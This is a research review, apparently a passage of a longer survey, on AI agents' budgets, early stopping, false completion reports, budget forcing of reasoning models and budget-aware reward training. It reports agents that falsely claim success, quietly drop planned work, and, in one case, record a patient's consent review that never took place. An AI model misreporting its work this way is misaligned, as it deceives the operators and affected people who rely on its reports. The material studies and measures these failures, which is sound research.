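Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents far larger budgets. Each agent received the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had to write its own paper on that question. It had $3,000 for model calls, separate funds for computing, and five days, later extended to six. The original authors reviewed the two resulting papers and firmly rejected both.

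Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8. They could check their spending, computing and remaining time at any point, and according to their logs they did so often. The researchers encouraged them to use what was left. Even so, one agent spent just over a third of its budget for model calls and the other about 40%. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewing subagent (a second agent working under it) rejected the paper again.

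Around the original deadline, these agents rated their own papers "Weak Reject" in their completion reports and listed what they would do with more time. Kirgis and colleagues then gave them another 24 hours. One agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed. The other submitted its final draft with another "Weak Reject" verdict, two hours left and 59% of its money for model calls unspent.

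The researchers suggest, much as Garikaparthi does, that agents judge time by human standards. An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but these agents didn't act as if they could. This fits the finding that newer agents tend to overestimate how long tasks will take them. If an agent expects a short experiment to take all day, seven hours may look like too little time to start one.

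A simpler possibility is that the agents had run out of ideas. They answered harsh reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never went back to try a fundamentally different approach. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that several more weeks would have changed the result. On this view, the agents left money unspent because the project had stalled, and spending it on the same approach would have gained little.

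A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gives this view some support. Whenever the agent stopped with budget left, another model reviewed the draft and the harness restarted the agent. The agent spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The paper had many of the same faults as the first two. The restarts may have caused the agent to run short of money at the end instead of leaving some unspent, but this was a single run with a different model and harness.

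Other evaluations have also had to prompt agents to continue. In PostTrainBench, agents train small language models within a fixed time. According to a leaderboard note that Kirgis and colleagues quote, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Liu and colleagues' "Wait" message similarly kept search agents working. Scores obtained this way reflect both the agent and the prompting, so an operator who lets the agent stop the first time it tries may get worse results.

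### Finishing the work without reporting it

Some agents make the opposite error and continue after finishing the task. In the simulated houses that Chen and colleagues used, an episode allows 5 to 40 steps, depending on the task. The system prompt published with the study doesn't mention this limit, so the agents had no obvious way to know when they were about to run out of steps.

In 201 of the 399 episodes in which InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state, it used up its steps without reporting success. A higher limit would probably have changed few of these outcomes. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, correct reports came on average within two steps of success, so an agent that hadn't reported by then was unlikely to do so later. But some agents may have reached the goal only on their last step, especially in tasks with a five-step limit, and had no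 step left to report it.

Other models reported too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report in 69.9% of episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have misjudged the situation or may use reporting as a default way to end the episode.

Reducing one error can increase the other. In a second experiment, agents received feedback after each action on whether an object was out of reach or their path was blocked, but not on whether they had reached the goal. With this feedback, Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 10.8 steps instead of 6.8. Its rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but the share of episodes that ran out of steps without a report rose by 8.5 points, and its success rate rose by only 0.9 points. Counting only false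 reports would therefore have overstated the improvement.

BABA-Bench's published counts contain hints of the same behavior. Of the 251 runs that used all 150 actions, 32 had achieved every required outcome by the end.

Measuring both errors requires separate records of what the agent claimed and what it achieved. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test. Agents write code to control a simulated two-armed robot on 25 tasks, such as stacking objects or passing them from one hand to the other. An agent claims to have finished by calling a function named "done", which ends its run. The harness can also end the run when a budget runs out. A program that the agent can't see then checks the physical result.

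| Result of the check | Agent called "done" | Budget ran out first |
|---|---|---|
| Task achieved | Success, correctly reported | Success, never reported |
| Task not achieved | False completion claim | Cut off without a claim |

A success rate alone would not distinguish the two kinds of failure in the bottom row. In CodeActionBench, 491 of 675 attempts failed. An agent that was cut off might have succeeded with a larger budget, but one that wrongly called "done" mainly needed a better way to check its work. Lyu and colleagues list judging completion among the recurring difficulties. The robot can make every movement it was told to make and still leave an object in the wrong place.

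Unlike Chen and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues give full credit when an agent succeeds but doesn't report it, because they score only the physical result. This measures manipulation skill better, but Chen and colleagues' stricter rule better reflects the experience of an operator who has to wait and keep paying until the limit ends the run.

### Openly abandoned, quietly dropped or wrongly thought finished

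An agent that stops early may have detected that part of the job is missing. How it handles the missing part matters a lot to the person who receives the work.

An agent may openly abandon part of a task. For one research project, Kirgis and colleagues asked an agent to design a detector for a certain kind of change in the data that a model receives. The agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within the first fourteen hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The expert reviewer called this conclusion a huge leap from a few failed attempts, but any reader could see that the agent had given up on building the detector. The coding agents that named a failing test before stopping were also open about what they had left unfinished.

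The agent on the other research project dropped work more quietly. It had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. After a quick test of the first gave some positive results, it disregarded the other two and stopped exploring after only five hours.

In a patient-advocacy run, Claude Opus 5 recorded a skipped task as done. While filling in a consent form for a patient who wanted a mobility scooter, it ticked a box confirming that the patient had reviewed when the consent would end and how to withdraw it. It had never raised the subject with the patient. At that point, step 34, it had more than 100 of its 150 actions left, so asking would have used little of its remaining budget. All 16 runs that reached the required outcomes in this case contained a false authorization on the same form.

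In other runs, the agent seems to have made an honest mistake. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed every public test, which gave it some reason to call the work complete, but not enough. The program gave the wrong size to "floats" (elements that text flows around). Only 2 of the public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 of the hidden ones.

It can be hard to tell from a log which of these categories a case belongs to. In another coding task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program produce an invalid number where the documentation called for zero. It accepted the result on the grounds that the code it had inherited did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. The agent gave a reason, so it hadn't overlooked the problem, but it isn't clear whether that reason was a mistaken belief or a convenient excuse.

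Each kind of unfinished work needs a different check. When the agent openly abandons a part, someone has to read the final report and decide whether that part matters. Quietly dropped work is easier to find by comparing the result with the original plan and instructions. When the agent mistakenly believes it has finished, the work needs tests that the agent didn't write. More time would give the agent a chance to do the missing work in each case, but the agents in the runs above had plenty of time and didn't use it.

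### What a fixed limit leaves unknown

These studies are good evidence that agents often stop early and make false claims when they aren't close to a limit. They can't show whether a nearer limit makes this more common, because none of them gave the same agents a range of limits on the same tasks. Kirgis and colleagues came closest when they added a day to both projects, but they had no comparison group that kept the original deadline.

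Comparing runs that stopped early with runs that came near the limit in the same study could mislead. The long runs are likely to involve harder tasks and slower models, and either could change the rate of false claims. BABA-Bench is a promising source of data because agents can submit a summary even after they reach the limit, but the published totals combine these summaries with those from runs that ended earlier.

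A limit might also affect an agent long before the agent reaches it. An agent that knows it has two hours may choose a simple design in the first five minutes, finish it after 40, and report that it is done. The log would show 80 unused minutes, but the limit may still be why the work fell short. Few of the coding agents gave the time limit as their reason for stopping, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

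An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning limits of, for example, one, two and four hours to runs on the same tasks, and telling only some agents their limit. A hard cap would complicate the comparison, because it cuts some agents off before they can make a claim. Suppose that with a generous limit, 40 of 100 runs end in a false claim and 10 are cut off, while with a tight limit, 25 end in a false claim and 45 are cut off. The agents needn't have become any more honest or accurate for false claims to fall in this way. Letting every agent submit a short final report at the limit, as BABA-Bench does, would avoid most of this problem.

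## Forcing a model to stop or continue reasoning

The agents in the previous section chose when to stop, and often chose badly. When a model answers a single question without tools, the harness can override that choice. Reasoning models write a chain of reasoning, then a special marker, then their answer. A harness can shorten the reasoning by inserting the marker early, or extend it by removing the marker when the model writes it. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) introduced this method and called it budget forcing.

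### How budget forcing works

Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. They then controlled the resulting model, s1-32B, from outside as it wrote. The procedure is roughly this:

```
used = 0
waits = 0
repeat:
    token = the model's next token
    if token is the end marker and waits < waits_wanted:
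        discard it and append "Wait"
        waits = waits + 1
    else:
        append token
        if token is the end marker: leave the loop
    used = used + 1
    if used = limit:
        append the end marker and "Final Answer:"
        leave the loop
let the model write its answer
```

In the paper's example, the model had to count how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry". It went through the word letter by letter, missed one r, concluded there were two and tried to stop. The harness discarded the end marker and added "Wait". The model then reread the question, counted again and correctly answered three.

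If the limit had instead come after the sixth letter, when the count stood at one, the harness would have inserted the marker and "Final Answer:", and the model would have had to answer from an unfinished count. It might have answered one, or it might still have given the right number. Either way, the operator would have received an answer instead of reasoning that breaks off.

### Asking for a length and enforcing one

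Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing with asking the model to reason for a certain length. They trained one version of the model on questions that each stated a token limit, such as 2,048, matched to the length of the worked reasoning. They tested it on AIME24, which has 30 problems from a US school mathematics competition, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

| Stated limit (tokens) | Thinking tokens used | Accuracy | Thinking tokens with a forced stop | Accuracy with a forced stop |
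|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7,939 | 26.7% | 1,024 | 3.3% |
| 2,048 | 7,158 | 30.0% | 2,048 | 30.0% |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | 33.3% | 4,031 | 33.3% |
| 8,192 | 7,108 | 33.3% | 5,664 | 33.3% |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | 40.0% | 6,330 | 40.0% |

The model used between 7,100 and 8,300 tokens whatever the prompt asked for. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that it can't reliably count tokens, even after training to do so.

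Another version of the model counted down its reasoning steps as it wrote ("64 steps left", "63 steps left"). When asked for 16 steps it used 123, and when asked for 256 it used 136. Sometimes it continued past zero to "-1 steps left". When the harness enforced the 16-step limit, the model wrote longer steps, averaging 96 tokens instead of the 56 it used with a limit of 256.

The researchers also told s1-32B to think for a short or a long time. On AIME24, both instructions lengthened its reasoning and lowered its accuracy. With no instruction, it used 6,109 tokens and scored 50.0%. It used 8,033 tokens and scored 30.0% when told to think for a short time, and used 9,651 tokens and scored 36.7% when told to think for a long time. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, telling it to think for a short time cut its reasoning from 3,298 tokens to 2,537 and its accuracy from 93.0% to 90.4%.

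To compare the methods, Muennighoff and colleagues defined three measures: control, scaling and performance. Performance is simply the best accuracy that a method reaches in any tested setting. Control is the share of tested settings in which the model's average use stays within the allowed range:

control = settings within range / settings tested

Control is the share of settings in which a model keeps to its limit, unlike compliance, which counts individual runs. The model with a stated token limit kept to it in two of five settings, so its control is 40%. That figure overstates how well it followed the limits, because both successes came at limits above the roughly 7,500 tokens it would have used anyway.

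Scaling is the average slope of accuracy against thinking tokens over every pair of settings. If f(a) is the accuracy at an average of a tokens, each pair with b > a contributes

(f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a)

A model that scores 30% with 2,000 tokens and 40% with 6,000 has a slope of 2.5 points per 1,000 tokens.

| Method | Control | Scaling | Best AIME24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
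| Stated token limit | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| Stated token limit, forced stop | 100% | 13 | 40.0% |
| Stated step limit | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Stated step limit, forced stop | 100% | 6 | 36.7% |
| "Short" or "long" instruction | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |

Budget forcing has perfect control by construction because the harness stops the model. The scaling figures are much less reliable. When a token limit is stated but not enforced, one setting uses 50 more tokens than another and solves one fewer problem, and that pair alone gives a slope of −67 points per 1,000 tokens. Applying the formula to the averages in the first table gives −4.8 points per 1,000 tokens without a forced stop and 6.7 with one. The paper reports −24 and 13, and a change of units can't explain the difference. The reported slopes have the same signs as the recalculated ones, but their sizes deserve little weight.

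The scores in the accuracy column aren't directly comparable either, because the versions with token and step limits were fine-tuned differently from s1-32B, which already scored 50.0% with no control.

### Very small budgets and markers of what remains

Stating a token budget in the prompt can save tokens if the budget suits the question. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes a method in which the model first estimates how many tokens a question needs, and the harness then puts that estimate into the prompt as the budget. In the paper's experiments, budgets within a reasonable range reduced token use while preserving accuracy. When the budget was very small, however, the model exceeded it and could use more tokens than it did with a reasonable budget.

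Later results support this only in part. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with requested budgets of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024. Both models tended toward a length that depended on the problem. But the smaller request still shortened the reasoning, so there was no rebound. A budget of 256 tokens, about a third of what Qwen3-8B used with the largest budget, may not be small enough to cause one. Accuracy was the same at every budget, which suggests that much of the reasoning on these easy problems was unnecessary.

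The s1 results are inconclusive. The model used more tokens with a limit of 1,024 than with 2,048, but the most with 4,096, so the differences look like noise. The instruction to think briefly backfired more clearly on AIME24, although it contained no number.

The harness can count tokens for models that can't. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts special tokens into the chain of reasoning that give the model its remaining budget, whereas the step countdown in s1 relies on the model to keep count. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023 (another competition), BudgetThinker was on average 4.2% more accurate than the original model across a range of budgets, and 5.7% more accurate than ThinkPrune, a method that trains models to reason more briefly. ThinkPrune often left much of the budget unused, while BudgetThinker used nearly all of it without large overruns.

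The original model had neither the markers nor the training to use them, so the 4.2% reflects the combined effect of both. Still, the result is consistent with the Budget Tracker experiments, in which giving agents an external count also helped them use more of their allowance.

### Whether more forced thinking helps

The best-known claim about budget forcing is that adding "Wait" raised s1-32B's accuracy on AIME24 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The researchers also compared different added words while suppressing the end marker twice. With "Wait", the model solved one more problem than it did without forcing. With "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word, it solved the same number as without forcing. By the sixth suppression the gains had levelled off, and too many suppressions could send the model into repetitive loops.

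*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the rising accuracy curve in s1 to the settings in which the harness cuts reasoning short. In those settings, accuracy rises toward the model's normal level as the cap loosens, which shows that cutting reasoning short lowers accuracy but not that extra thinking improves it. The same analysis found that adding "Wait" can make a model switch back and forth between answers.

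Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested longer extensions. They used three small models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In every combination of model and test, accuracy rose at first and then fell. The figures for the smallest model are:

| Test | Normal thinking | After some forced thinking | After much more |
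|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.2% (385 tokens) | 87.3% (1,100 tokens) | 70.3% (15,980 tokens) |
| MATH-500 | 83.2% (2,657 tokens) | about 84.7% (4,983 tokens) | 78.3% (16,109 tokens) |

Ghosal and colleagues explain this pattern by variance. Suppose a model's answers follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and the reward for an answer follows another bell curve with mean μ₂ and variance σ₂². Writing S for σ₁² + σ₂² and d for the distance between the means, the expected reward is

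E = 1/√(2πS) × exp(−d² / 2S)

When the model's answers are centered away from the target, a wider spread puts some of them near it, but too wide a spread leaves few there. The expected reward peaks at S = d². For example, with d = 3 and σ₂² = 1, the expected reward is 0.030 when σ₁² is 1, 0.081 when it is 8, and 0.038 when it is 99. Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains an illusion because the model gets more answers right without their center moving any closer to the target.

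In support of this claim, the model's answers did become more varied with longer reasoning. On GSM8K, extending reasoning from 385 to 6,136 tokens raised the entropy of its answers, a measure of how much they differ between samples, from 0.23 to 2.79.

This explains the decline better than the early gain. The formula gives partial reward to an answer close to the target, but a mathematics answer is either right or wrong, and random scatter would rarely produce the exact number. The model was also right more than four times out of five before any forcing, so random changes should have spoiled more answers than they fixed.

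*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2025) studied the same three models and found the opposite balance. It replaced "Wait" with a new token and used reinforcement learning to train that token's internal representation to improve the final answer, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. With up to two forced continuations on GSM8K, the smallest model changed about 7% of its answers from wrong to right and about 3% from right to wrong. This looks more like correction than luck, at least for a trained token and a short extension.

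With up to three continuations and a budget of 9,216 tokens, the results were:

| Model | Test | No forcing | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | GSM8K | 78.1% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| | MATH500 | 79.9% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| | AIME24 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | GSM8K | 88.8% | 91.7% | 94.9% |
| | MATH500 | 89.4% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| | AIME24 | 46.1% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama, 8B | GSM8K | 78.4% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
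| | MATH500 | 79.6% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| | AIME24 | 35.7% | 38.4% | 41.3% |

The standard errors are at most about 0.4 points on GSM8K and MATH500 and 0.9 on AIME24. Most of the gains on the two easier tests are therefore well beyond chance, but on AIME24 only the Llama model improved clearly. (The paper's abstract cites smaller gains on GSM8K, of 1.3 points for "Wait" and 4.2 for the learned token, probably from another setting.)

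The measured effect of forcing depends on how answers are graded. Ringel and colleagues first graded answers with a program that expected a fixed format. "Wait" lowered the smallest model's score on GSM8K from 66.0% to 62.9%, and the learned token raised it to 80.9%. When another model checked the answers that the program couldn't read, "Wait" raised the score, and the learned token's gain shrank from 14.8 points to 5.6. Some of the original gain came from the training, which also rewarded correct formatting.

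The two studies of small models are compatible. Three continuations within 9,216 tokens probably fall on the rising or flat part of Ghosal and colleagues' curves, before the steep losses. A few forced continuations seem to help small models on problems they can nearly solve.

Forcing a model to keep reasoning doesn't help with every kind of task. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) added a single "wait" when eight models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, tried to stop reasoning about a translation. Of 64 quality scores, 55 fell. The losses were no more than about 0.6 points on the two metrics that run from 0 to 100, and a few of the Qwen models improved slightly on those metrics. For most of the mid-sized models, 500 to 1,000 tokens of thinking did improve the translation when they were revising their own finished draft.

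Ghosal and colleagues recommend using extra tokens for several separate attempts and taking the most common answer. On GSM8K, using a 16,000-token budget this way raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1%, while using it for repeated "Wait" prompts lowered accuracy by 11.8%.

None of these tests of "Wait" used a leading 2026 model. Newer reasoning models may gain less from adding the word, because they already recheck their work without a prompt. In *Mid-Think* (2026), Qwen3-14B wrote "wait" 59,288 times on MATH500 with its full reasoning budget and 329 times with reasoning off.

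### Answers from unfinished reasoning

Forcing a model to stop has more predictable results than forcing it to continue. *Mid-Think* gave Qwen3-14B different shares of its full reasoning budget on MATH500:

| Share of reasoning budget | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 899 | 86.3% |
| 10% | 1,563 | 87.4% |
| 30% | 2,171 | 91.6% |
| 50% | 2,853 | 92.8% |
| 100% | 4,904 | 94.4% |

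Halving the budget preserved four-fifths of the benefit of reasoning and used 42% fewer tokens. On harder problems, accuracy can drop suddenly. In the s1 comparison above, the model solved as many AIME24 problems at 2,048 tokens as it did with over 7,000, but only one at 1,024. The average length at the two lowest limits equals the limit, so the harness must have cut off every run at those limits.

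A model also needs tokens for its answer after it stops reasoning. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compared a single cap of 512 tokens on the whole response with separate limits, which forced thinking to end after 512 tokens and allowed another 1,500 for the answer. With Qwen3-14B, the separate limits raised the share of responses with a readable answer by 53 to 78 percentage points, depending on the task. They had the intended effect in 9 of 12 combinations of model and task, and in two of the other three the model had no truncation to fix. The separate limits also allowed almost four times as many tokens in total, so the forced stop can't explain all of the improvement. But an operator who sets one limit for reasoning and answer together risks getting no answer.

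The text that follows the end marker also affects the answer. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes adding "Final Answer:" for mathematics and the opening marks of a code block for programming, so that the model answers immediately. Without such a prompt, a model may continue reasoning in its answer. This may be what happened when Muennighoff and colleagues cut the step-counting version off at 16 steps. Its answers averaged 1,111 tokens, compared with 665 when it had finished thinking, and it scored 23.3%. The version cut off at 1,024 tokens gave answers of only 15 tokens and scored 3.3%. The step-counting version had also used about 500 more thinking tokens, so its longer answers probably explain only part of the difference in scores. A cap on thinking may therefore save fewer tokens than it appears to, because the model does some of its reasoning in the answer.

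Current models don't always make good use of their own unfinished reasoning. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) cut off seven models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 Flash, at 1,500 tokens and compared each model's forced answer with the answer of a second model that read the unfinished reasoning. For the five models that had to answer at once, the second model was 2.9 points more accurate on average. For the other two, where the harness closed the reasoning before the model answered, the gap was 7.2 points. When the reasoning was complete, the second model gave almost the same answers as the first on the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

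Unfinished reasoning thus seems to contain information that the forced answer leaves out. But the second model may also have added its own knowledge, which would matter more when the reasoning was incomplete.

Ending the reasoning gradually may also help. In the translation study by Li and colleagues, the harness counted thinking tokens and, near 95% of the budget, raised the probability of a line break and of the end marker. If the model still hadn't stopped, the harness forced a line break as the second-to-last token and the end marker as the last. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the model would have about 50 tokens to finish a sentence or reach a conclusion.

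The design is sensible, but Li and colleagues didn't compare it with an abrupt stop. Their task would have shown little difference anyway, because translation quality barely changed between budgets of about 100 and 2,000 tokens for most of their general-purpose models. *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025) does compare a gradual method with budget forcing, at a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. It presents MATH-500 problems that the gradual method solved and budget forcing didn't, but the researchers chose these as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the gradual method helps. A fair test would stop the same chains of reasoning both gradually and abruptly at several limits and count the correct answers.

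A harness could also end the reasoning once the model's provisional answer stops changing. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) argues that this isn't safe, because an answer can stay the same for some time before further reasoning reveals a mistake. It cites the s1 result, in which some chains of reasoning that had already reached an answer reached a better one after "Wait". In the raspberry example, stopping at the first settled count would have given the wrong answer of two.

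### When the model can also act

If the harness cuts off a chain of reasoning, the worst result is a wrong or missing answer, because reasoning changes nothing outside the conversation. The operator can discard the text and try again. But when the harness cuts off an agent, the actions the agent has already taken remain in effect. For example, an agent changing a customer's flight might cancel the old booking in one tool call and make the new one in the next. If the harness stops the agent between the two calls, the customer has no flight, and asking the agent for a final answer doesn't restore the booking.

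If the harness ends an agent's reasoning before a tool call, even within a single step, the model has to choose an action after less thought, and that action might be a payment or a deletion. The accuracy tables above count all wrong answers equally, so they give little indication of how often this would lead to a harmful action.

Taking the most common of several answers is also harder than it is for a mathematics problem, where attempts don't interfere with each other. Five attempts at the flight change could produce five bookings unless each runs in a separate copy of the system.

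The poor results from repeated "Wait" may not carry over to agents either. A model that only reasons gets no new information when it checks its work, but an agent can run a test or open another page. This may be why the tool-call version of "Wait" kept helping search agents that could see their budget. Continuing can also lead an agent to damage finished work, for example by editing code that already passed its tests.

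## Training with hard cut-offs and with penalties for overspending

A harness can force a trained model to stop, but it doesn't change the model's habits. Training can teach an agent to fit its work to its budget. During training, researchers can either end each run at the budget limit or let it finish and lower its reward for going over.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of these choices for agents. The team, from Apple and the University of Oxford, trained two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, under eleven reward schemes. One scheme rewarded success alone, and the other ten also depended on the budget.

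### Why the agent has to see what is left

Most of the training took place in AppWorld, where an agent does everyday digital jobs by writing Python code that calls simulated apps, such as those for music and payments. The other environment was BabyAI, a text-based grid world where the agent moves around, opens doors and picks up objects. The budget counted steps, app calls or generated tokens in AppWorld, and turns in BabyAI. Each trained model had only one kind of budget, but the size of that budget varied between runs.

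For the 9-billion-parameter model, the step budgets in training were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. The researchers took these from the 1st to the 90th percentile of the number of steps used by a model trained only to succeed. At the tightest budget, an agent therefore had to finish within 10 steps, which almost none of that model's runs had done.

The prompt stated the total budget, and the harness added the remaining amount after every turn. The agent needs to know the remaining amount because its best next action depends on it. An agent that has found most of the information for a task should look up the rest if it has ten steps left, but answer if it has only one. If its input looks the same in both cases, training makes further searching more likely after runs with a large budget and less likely after runs with a small one, so the model can learn only a compromise between the two.

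A problem set up with this number included is a budgeted decision process, an idea that Lamb and colleagues take from earlier work on reinforcement learning. It treats the remaining budget b as part of the agent's situation and updates it after each action:

b at the next turn = b now − cost of the action

An agent that knows its total budget could use its own history to work out how much is left. That is easy enough with steps, but models count tokens poorly, so it is safer for the harness to do the subtraction.

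Agents can meet a target for average spending even when many runs overspend. If half the runs with a 20-step budget take 10 steps and half take 30, the average is 20, but half the runs overspend. When the average covers different budgets, savings on generous budgets can also cancel out overspending on tight ones. Two of the ten schemes therefore track how often the agent overspends at each budget separately.

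### What each scheme rewards

In training, the model tries each task eight times with the same budget. The training method scores each run and subtracts the group's average score. It then makes the choices in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely, so only score differences within the group affect what the model learns.

Let R be 1 if a run solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. Let c be the amount spent divided by the budget, so c = 1.2 means 20% over. The expression 1[c > 1] equals 1 when the run overspends and 0 otherwise. Seven of the schemes are:

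| Scheme | Reward |
|---|---|
| Trunc | R when the harness ends the run, which it does before any action that would exceed the budget |
| Gate | R × 1[c ≤ 1] |
| Gate-Neg | R × 1[c ≤ 1] − 1[c > 1] |
| Linear-Mag | R − ½ × min(1, max(0, c − 1)) |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, c/2) |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2 × max(0, c − 1)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) |
| Dual | R − ½ × min(1, max(0, c − 1)) − Λ × 1[c > 1] |

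Trunc is the hard cut-off, which stops the run at the limit. Gate lets the run finish but gives no reward if the agent solves the task after passing the limit. Gate-Neg deducts a full point for overspending, whether or not the agent solved the task. Linear-Mag and Sigmoid-Gate deduct more the further a run goes over the limit. Linear-Cost deducts for every step, starting with the first.

Dual combines Linear-Mag's sliding penalty with a flat penalty, Λ, for any overspending. Training adjusts Λ separately for each budget. Λ rises when more than 5% of the runs at that budget overspend, falls when fewer do, and can't exceed ½. For example, if 45% of runs overspend, Λ for the larger model rises by 0.06 × (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.024 with each update and reaches its maximum after about 21 updates. Even at that maximum, a solved run that overspends never scores below a failed run that stays within budget.

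Lamb and colleagues say that developers of much larger models use both kinds of reward. They attribute Linear-Cost to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gate-Neg to Kimi K3, whose developers train a separate expert model for each level of effort and then combine these experts into one model.

To see how the schemes differ, take a budget of 20 steps and a group of four runs instead of eight. Two runs solve the task, at 18 and 24 steps, and two fail, at 15 and 30. After subtracting the group's average, the scores are:

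| Scheme | Solved at 18 | Solved at 24 | Failed at 15 | Failed at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Trunc | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gate-Neg | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Linear-Mag | 0.59 | 0.49 | −0.41 | −0.66 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.59 | 0.44 | −0.33 | −0.71 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 0.66 | 0.47 | −0.34 | −0.80 |
| Dual, Λ = ½ | 0.84 | 0.24 | −0.16 | −0.91 |

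Under Gate-Neg, the run that failed at 15 steps gets a positive score, so training makes that kind of run more likely. An agent can earn the same score on a hard task by giving up early. The four softer schemes reinforce the solution at 24 steps, which shows the model how to do the task but also rewards it for going over the limit.

Trunc produces the same numbers as Gate because the harness stops the second and fourth runs at step 20, before either has succeeded. Gate's training data, unlike Trunc's, includes the steps these runs take after step 20 (four in one and ten in the other), and those steps count against the behavior that led to them.

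Under a hard cut-off, some groups of runs provide no training signal. Suppose all four runs in a group solve the task but go over budget, taking 24, 28, 32 and 36 steps. Gate scores every run 0 and Gate-Neg scores every run −1, so subtracting the group average leaves zero for each run. Linear-Mag gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which still favors the shorter runs. Groups like this are common early in training when budgets are tight, which seems like a strong argument for a sliding penalty.

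### Success within budget

The researchers tested the trained models on new tasks in eight settings, with three kinds of budget in AppWorld and one in BabyAI for each of two model sizes. Each setting had 6 to 20 budgets. At each budget, they measured how far each scheme's success within budget fell below that of the best scheme.

| Scheme | Average shortfall (points) | Budgets where it was best | Budgets where it was within 2 points of the best |
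|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 10.8% | 38.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 12.4% | 39.8% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 11.6% | 39.3% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Sigmoid | 4.31 | 14.0% | 39.2% |
| Exp-Mag | 4.32 | 7.8% | 22.9% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 16.1% | 26.0% |
| Rate | 7.46 | 3.1% | 26.0% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 6.6% | 20.5% |
| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 3.1% | 6.5% |

Of the three remaining schemes, Sigmoid applies a smooth penalty that starts before the limit, and Exp-Mag exponentially shrinks the reward for a late success. Rate uses Dual's adjustable charge without the sliding penalty, and its charge can reach 1.

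The ranking doesn't depend only on how gentle the penalty is. The hard cut-off did badly, but Linear-Mag, one of the gentlest penalties, did worst by a wide margin. Gate came second, even though it gives a success that is one step over budget the same reward as a failure.

Dual and Linear-Mag differ only in Dual's fixed penalty for going over budget, which cut the average shortfall from 14.01 points to 2.92. Under Linear-Mag, a solution that uses at least twice the budget still earns half a point, and staying within budget earns only another half, so the agent has a fairly weak reason to economise. Rate, which has the fixed penalty but not the sliding one, fell 7.46 points short, so the sliding penalty helps too.

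Linear-Cost is harder to explain. Its scores in the four-run example are nearly the same as Linear-Mag's, and its penalty has the same slope past the budget. But Linear-Cost also rewards an agent with a 20-step budget for finishing in 10 steps instead of 18, which may teach it to use fewer steps under tight budgets too. Lamb and colleagues conclude that early pressure to finish doesn't necessarily improve success within budget, because Linear-Cost and Sigmoid did no better than Gate and Dual. Early pressure does look helpful, though, when the comparison is with Linear-Mag.

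Gate gets no training signal from a group in which every run overspends, but this matters less than it seems, since Gate still came within half a point of Dual. The training budgets probably covered a wide enough range that many groups contained at least one success within budget.

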